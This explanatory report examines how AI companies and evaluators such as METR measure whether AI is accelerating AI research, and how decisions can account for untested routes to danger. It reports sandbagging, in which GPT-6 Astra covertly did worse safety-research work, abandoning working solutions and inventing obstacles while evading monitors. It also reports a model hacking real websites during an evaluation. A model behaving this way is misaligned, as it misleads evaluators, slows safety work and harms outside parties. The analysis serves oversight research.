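METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating research in a dangerous field. Evidence from public use comes too late to inform a decision about release, and it doesn't exist for models that a company keeps to itself. By August Anthropic had such a model, an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model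 2"* (2026).

#### The revised definition

Under Anthropic's July policy, acceleration can meet the threshold without full automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would.

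Anthropic compares the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company could therefore, without meeting the threshold, double its progress by buying more computing power. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough either, because progress also depends on computing power.

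The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects this pace. Including expectations makes the warning come earlier, since benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened. But outsiders can check a measured trend more easily than an expectation.

#### A public figure below two

Anthropic's August report covered models up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

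METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If such estimates were typically off by 20%, there would be about a 47% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but a reader still learns much less from "less than a factor of 2" than from "about two, and possibly more".

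In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. Models can cross the threshold while that risk is still low, because an early warning should come before the danger is high.

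In a wider assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra concluded from this that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share offering that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

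Outsiders can't judge the forecasts behind that decision. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't name the models or state how much acceleration the company expects. Reviews also take time. METR published its review of the August report 16 weeks after July 15, and at the November doubling time, horizons would have roughly doubled in that time.

### Abilities that arrive without a trend

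An untested ability can be the last thing that a model lacks. In the earlier example of a project with five tested stages at 90% and one untested stage at 10%, the agent completes 6% of projects. If the untested stage also rises to 90%, it completes

0.9⁶ = 53%

The scores on the five tested stages stay the same while the share of finished projects rises ninefold. Anyone who follows only those scores would think the model had stopped improving.

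Anthropic's Model 2 may be a small example of abilities rising unevenly. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic hadn't given Model 2 the broad range of skills needed for a high index score. Part of the 12.5-point rise could also be noise or a difference in training, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, more than Mythos 5.

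Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions). There is no strong evidence that research judgment has made such a jump, but TASTE is a small test. Nobody runs anything like it on every new model, so companies would have to start measuring research judgment before they could see a trend in it.

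Even where measurements exist, people can notice an acceleration late. In a filing on November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past recognised accelerations only after they happened. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Models that do less than they can

A failed test shows a lack of ability only if the model tried. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks that differed in how they were described. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were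 described as capabilities research.

The six-percentage-point difference is larger than it may look, because the odds of success fell from 0.19 to 0.11. With the β of 0.6 from METR's original tasks, the same fall would divide a time horizon by about 1.9, equivalent to more than three months of progress at the current pace. An evaluator who measured only the safety version would underestimate the model by that much.

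The drop was greater where the model had ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many such tasks, like teaching other models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. A refusal also wouldn't have distorted the evaluation, because an evaluator can see it and leave the task out, whereas poor work that looks sincere is counted in the score. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause, though the gap grew during reinforcement learning. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so finding little sign of the problem in one model is weak evidence about its successor.

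OpenAI did not show that GPT-6 Astra holds back on tests of dangerous abilities. But a test that asks a model to help with something harmful could easily raise the same kind of doubts. Evaluators can check for this as OpenAI did, by describing the same task to the model in several ways. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If a little training improves its work greatly, the model probably had much of the ability already. The first check doesn't work well if the model does equally poor work under every description, and the second doesn't work well if it keeps doing poor work during training.

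### Faster capabilities research than safety research

Untested work can also hide the imbalance that Chan and colleagues warn about, in which AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If 80% of capabilities research and 40% of safety research are checkable, capabilities research becomes 3.6 times as fast and safety research only 1.6 times. Models would become more capable much faster than researchers learned how to make them safe, even if the company divided its staff and computers between the two kinds of research as before.

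*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, provides a test of this argument. It describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten measurable failures they targeted in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

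This is good evidence against the strong claim that AI can speed up only capabilities research. Some safety research has a clear measure of success, and agents can use it to try many methods and keep the best, as they do in coding. The study is weaker evidence about safety research as a whole, because someone had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them. Much of the remaining work is finding failures nobody has described, or deciding whether a low score on a deception test means a model is honest. A method can also reduce the measured failure without removing its cause. Testing the agents' methods on failures they could not measure, and on much larger models, would show how much of the gain carries over.

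The evidence on that remaining work is less encouraging. On TASTE, which consists of safety proposals, the best model still trailed experienced researchers. GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance would also slow safety research in particular. But capabilities research also has parts that are hard to check, such as deciding which ideas deserve a large training run, so less of it may be checkable than people assume.

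The important division is therefore between measurable and unmeasurable work. Safety research probably has more unmeasurable work, but nobody has measured how much more. A company could record how long comparable projects of each kind take to go from question to accepted result, and how the two averages change as AI improves.

### Deciding with untested routes

A company can explicitly account for what its tests don't cover when it makes a decision. Suppose it is deciding whether to let a new model work freely on the company's AI research, and the danger is that progress becomes too fast for people to oversee.

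The company should begin by listing every route to that danger it can think of, including those it can't test. The list will be incomplete. Anthropic's August report considers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause serious harm, and Mowshowitz objects that dealing with eight doesn't rule out a ninth. He compares the problem to testing a model on its training data. If the company designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, their success on those eight overstates how well they would handle one it didn't foresee. One way to estimate the size of this problem is to have an outside team write its own list first and count the routes the company missed.

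The next step is to set a margin, before the results arrive. It should cover both the error in the measurement and the progress that models will make before the next review:

action line = danger level ÷ (error factor × growth before the next review)

Suppose the company judges that a model with a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, could take over all the execution of research. It allows for the factor of 2.3 by which errors in human times could distort horizons, and it assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months. If it reviews the decision every three months, the action line is

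167 ÷ (2.3 × 2^(3/3.6)) = 41 hours

With a review every six months, the line is 23 hours. Public models with a 27-hour horizon would be below the first line and above the second. In February, Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, so its choice of interval could decide whether a model needs more safeguards. Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, but the company shouldn't raise the line for that reason, since the gap is uncertain and may close.

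For each route, the company should then name an observation that would change its decision. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Route | Current evidence | Observation that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI executes all research while people choose its direction | Benchmarks and company logs | The 50% horizon passes 41 hours |
| AI replaces researchers entirely | A few expert-graded papers | Blind reviewers accept one AI paper in ten |
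| AI chooses better research directions than staff do | Small, noisy tests of judgment | The model's predictions of which projects succeed match senior staff's |
| A route that nobody listed | None | An incident that no listed route explains |

Writing these down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify a change, but wants the standard for making one to be much higher when a model is about to cross the threshold.

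#### Evidence from people inside the company

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work within a company and see much of what its staff see. They can study work that tests don't cover, for example by reading project records and asking researchers which decisions they now leave to AI. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

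These terms are better than those for some earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. But even when reviewers have access, the public may not see all the evidence. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, for example, contained redactions.

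#### Evidence from incidents

Incidents can reveal behaviour that is too rare for tests to catch. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three cases it hacked real websites. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of including such a case. Anthropic discovered the problem when events at OpenAI prompted it to conduct a large review of past records. The absence of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has searched the records.

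Incidents can also change an overall assessment. Axios reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. A good incident record includes near misses and the number of runs in which a similar incident could have happened, since three cases in a thousand runs would be a much higher rate than three in 141,006.

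#### Evidence from expert panels

When no test covers a route to danger, a panel can estimate how likely that danger is. METR's criticisms of the February survey are a good guide to running one. METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an answer such as "below 1%". The organisers should also report how long each person has used the model, and follow up with everyone or nobody. Including outsiders would help too, because a company's staff share its culture and have a stake in the answer.

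A panel's average can look more precise than it is. Experts disagree about untested work, as the researchers in TASTE did, so a different group of the same size might give a noticeably different estimate. Panels, assessors and published reports may also depend on the same company data. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### The cost of false alarms

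Every margin makes false alarms more likely. If Anthropic had treated Opus 4.6's score of 0.613 as proof of danger, it would probably have been wrong, because METR later agreed that the model's risk was very low. A company that stops using a model loses its benefits, including any help with safety research, and may fall behind less careful competitors. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously.

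A simple rule is to take a precaution when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. A precaution that costs F and would avoid a loss of L if the danger were real is worth taking when the probability of danger is above F ÷ L. The table applies this rule to three increasingly strict responses, with illustrative costs in the same arbitrary units. Each row shows what the response adds to the one before.

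| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and monitor all AI development work | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Restrict the model to a few supervised teams | 9 | 450 | 2% |
| Stop using the model for research | 90 | 450 | 20% |

The model in the first example had a 3% chance of being dangerous after it failed the test. The company should monitor and restrict it, but the evidence doesn't justify stopping altogether. The people who estimate the probability should not also decide how bad each outcome would be, because someone who wants to release the model could adjust either judgment.

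Anthropic's plans for the threshold it has now met consist largely of measures like the first. They include recording critical AI development work, searching for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and testing models' alignment more systematically. A false alarm would do little harm here, so the company could reasonably take these steps even if its forecast of acceleration turned out wrong. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." If the leading companies agreed to take the same measures at the same threshold, a false alarm would still delay them all, but none would lose its position to the others.
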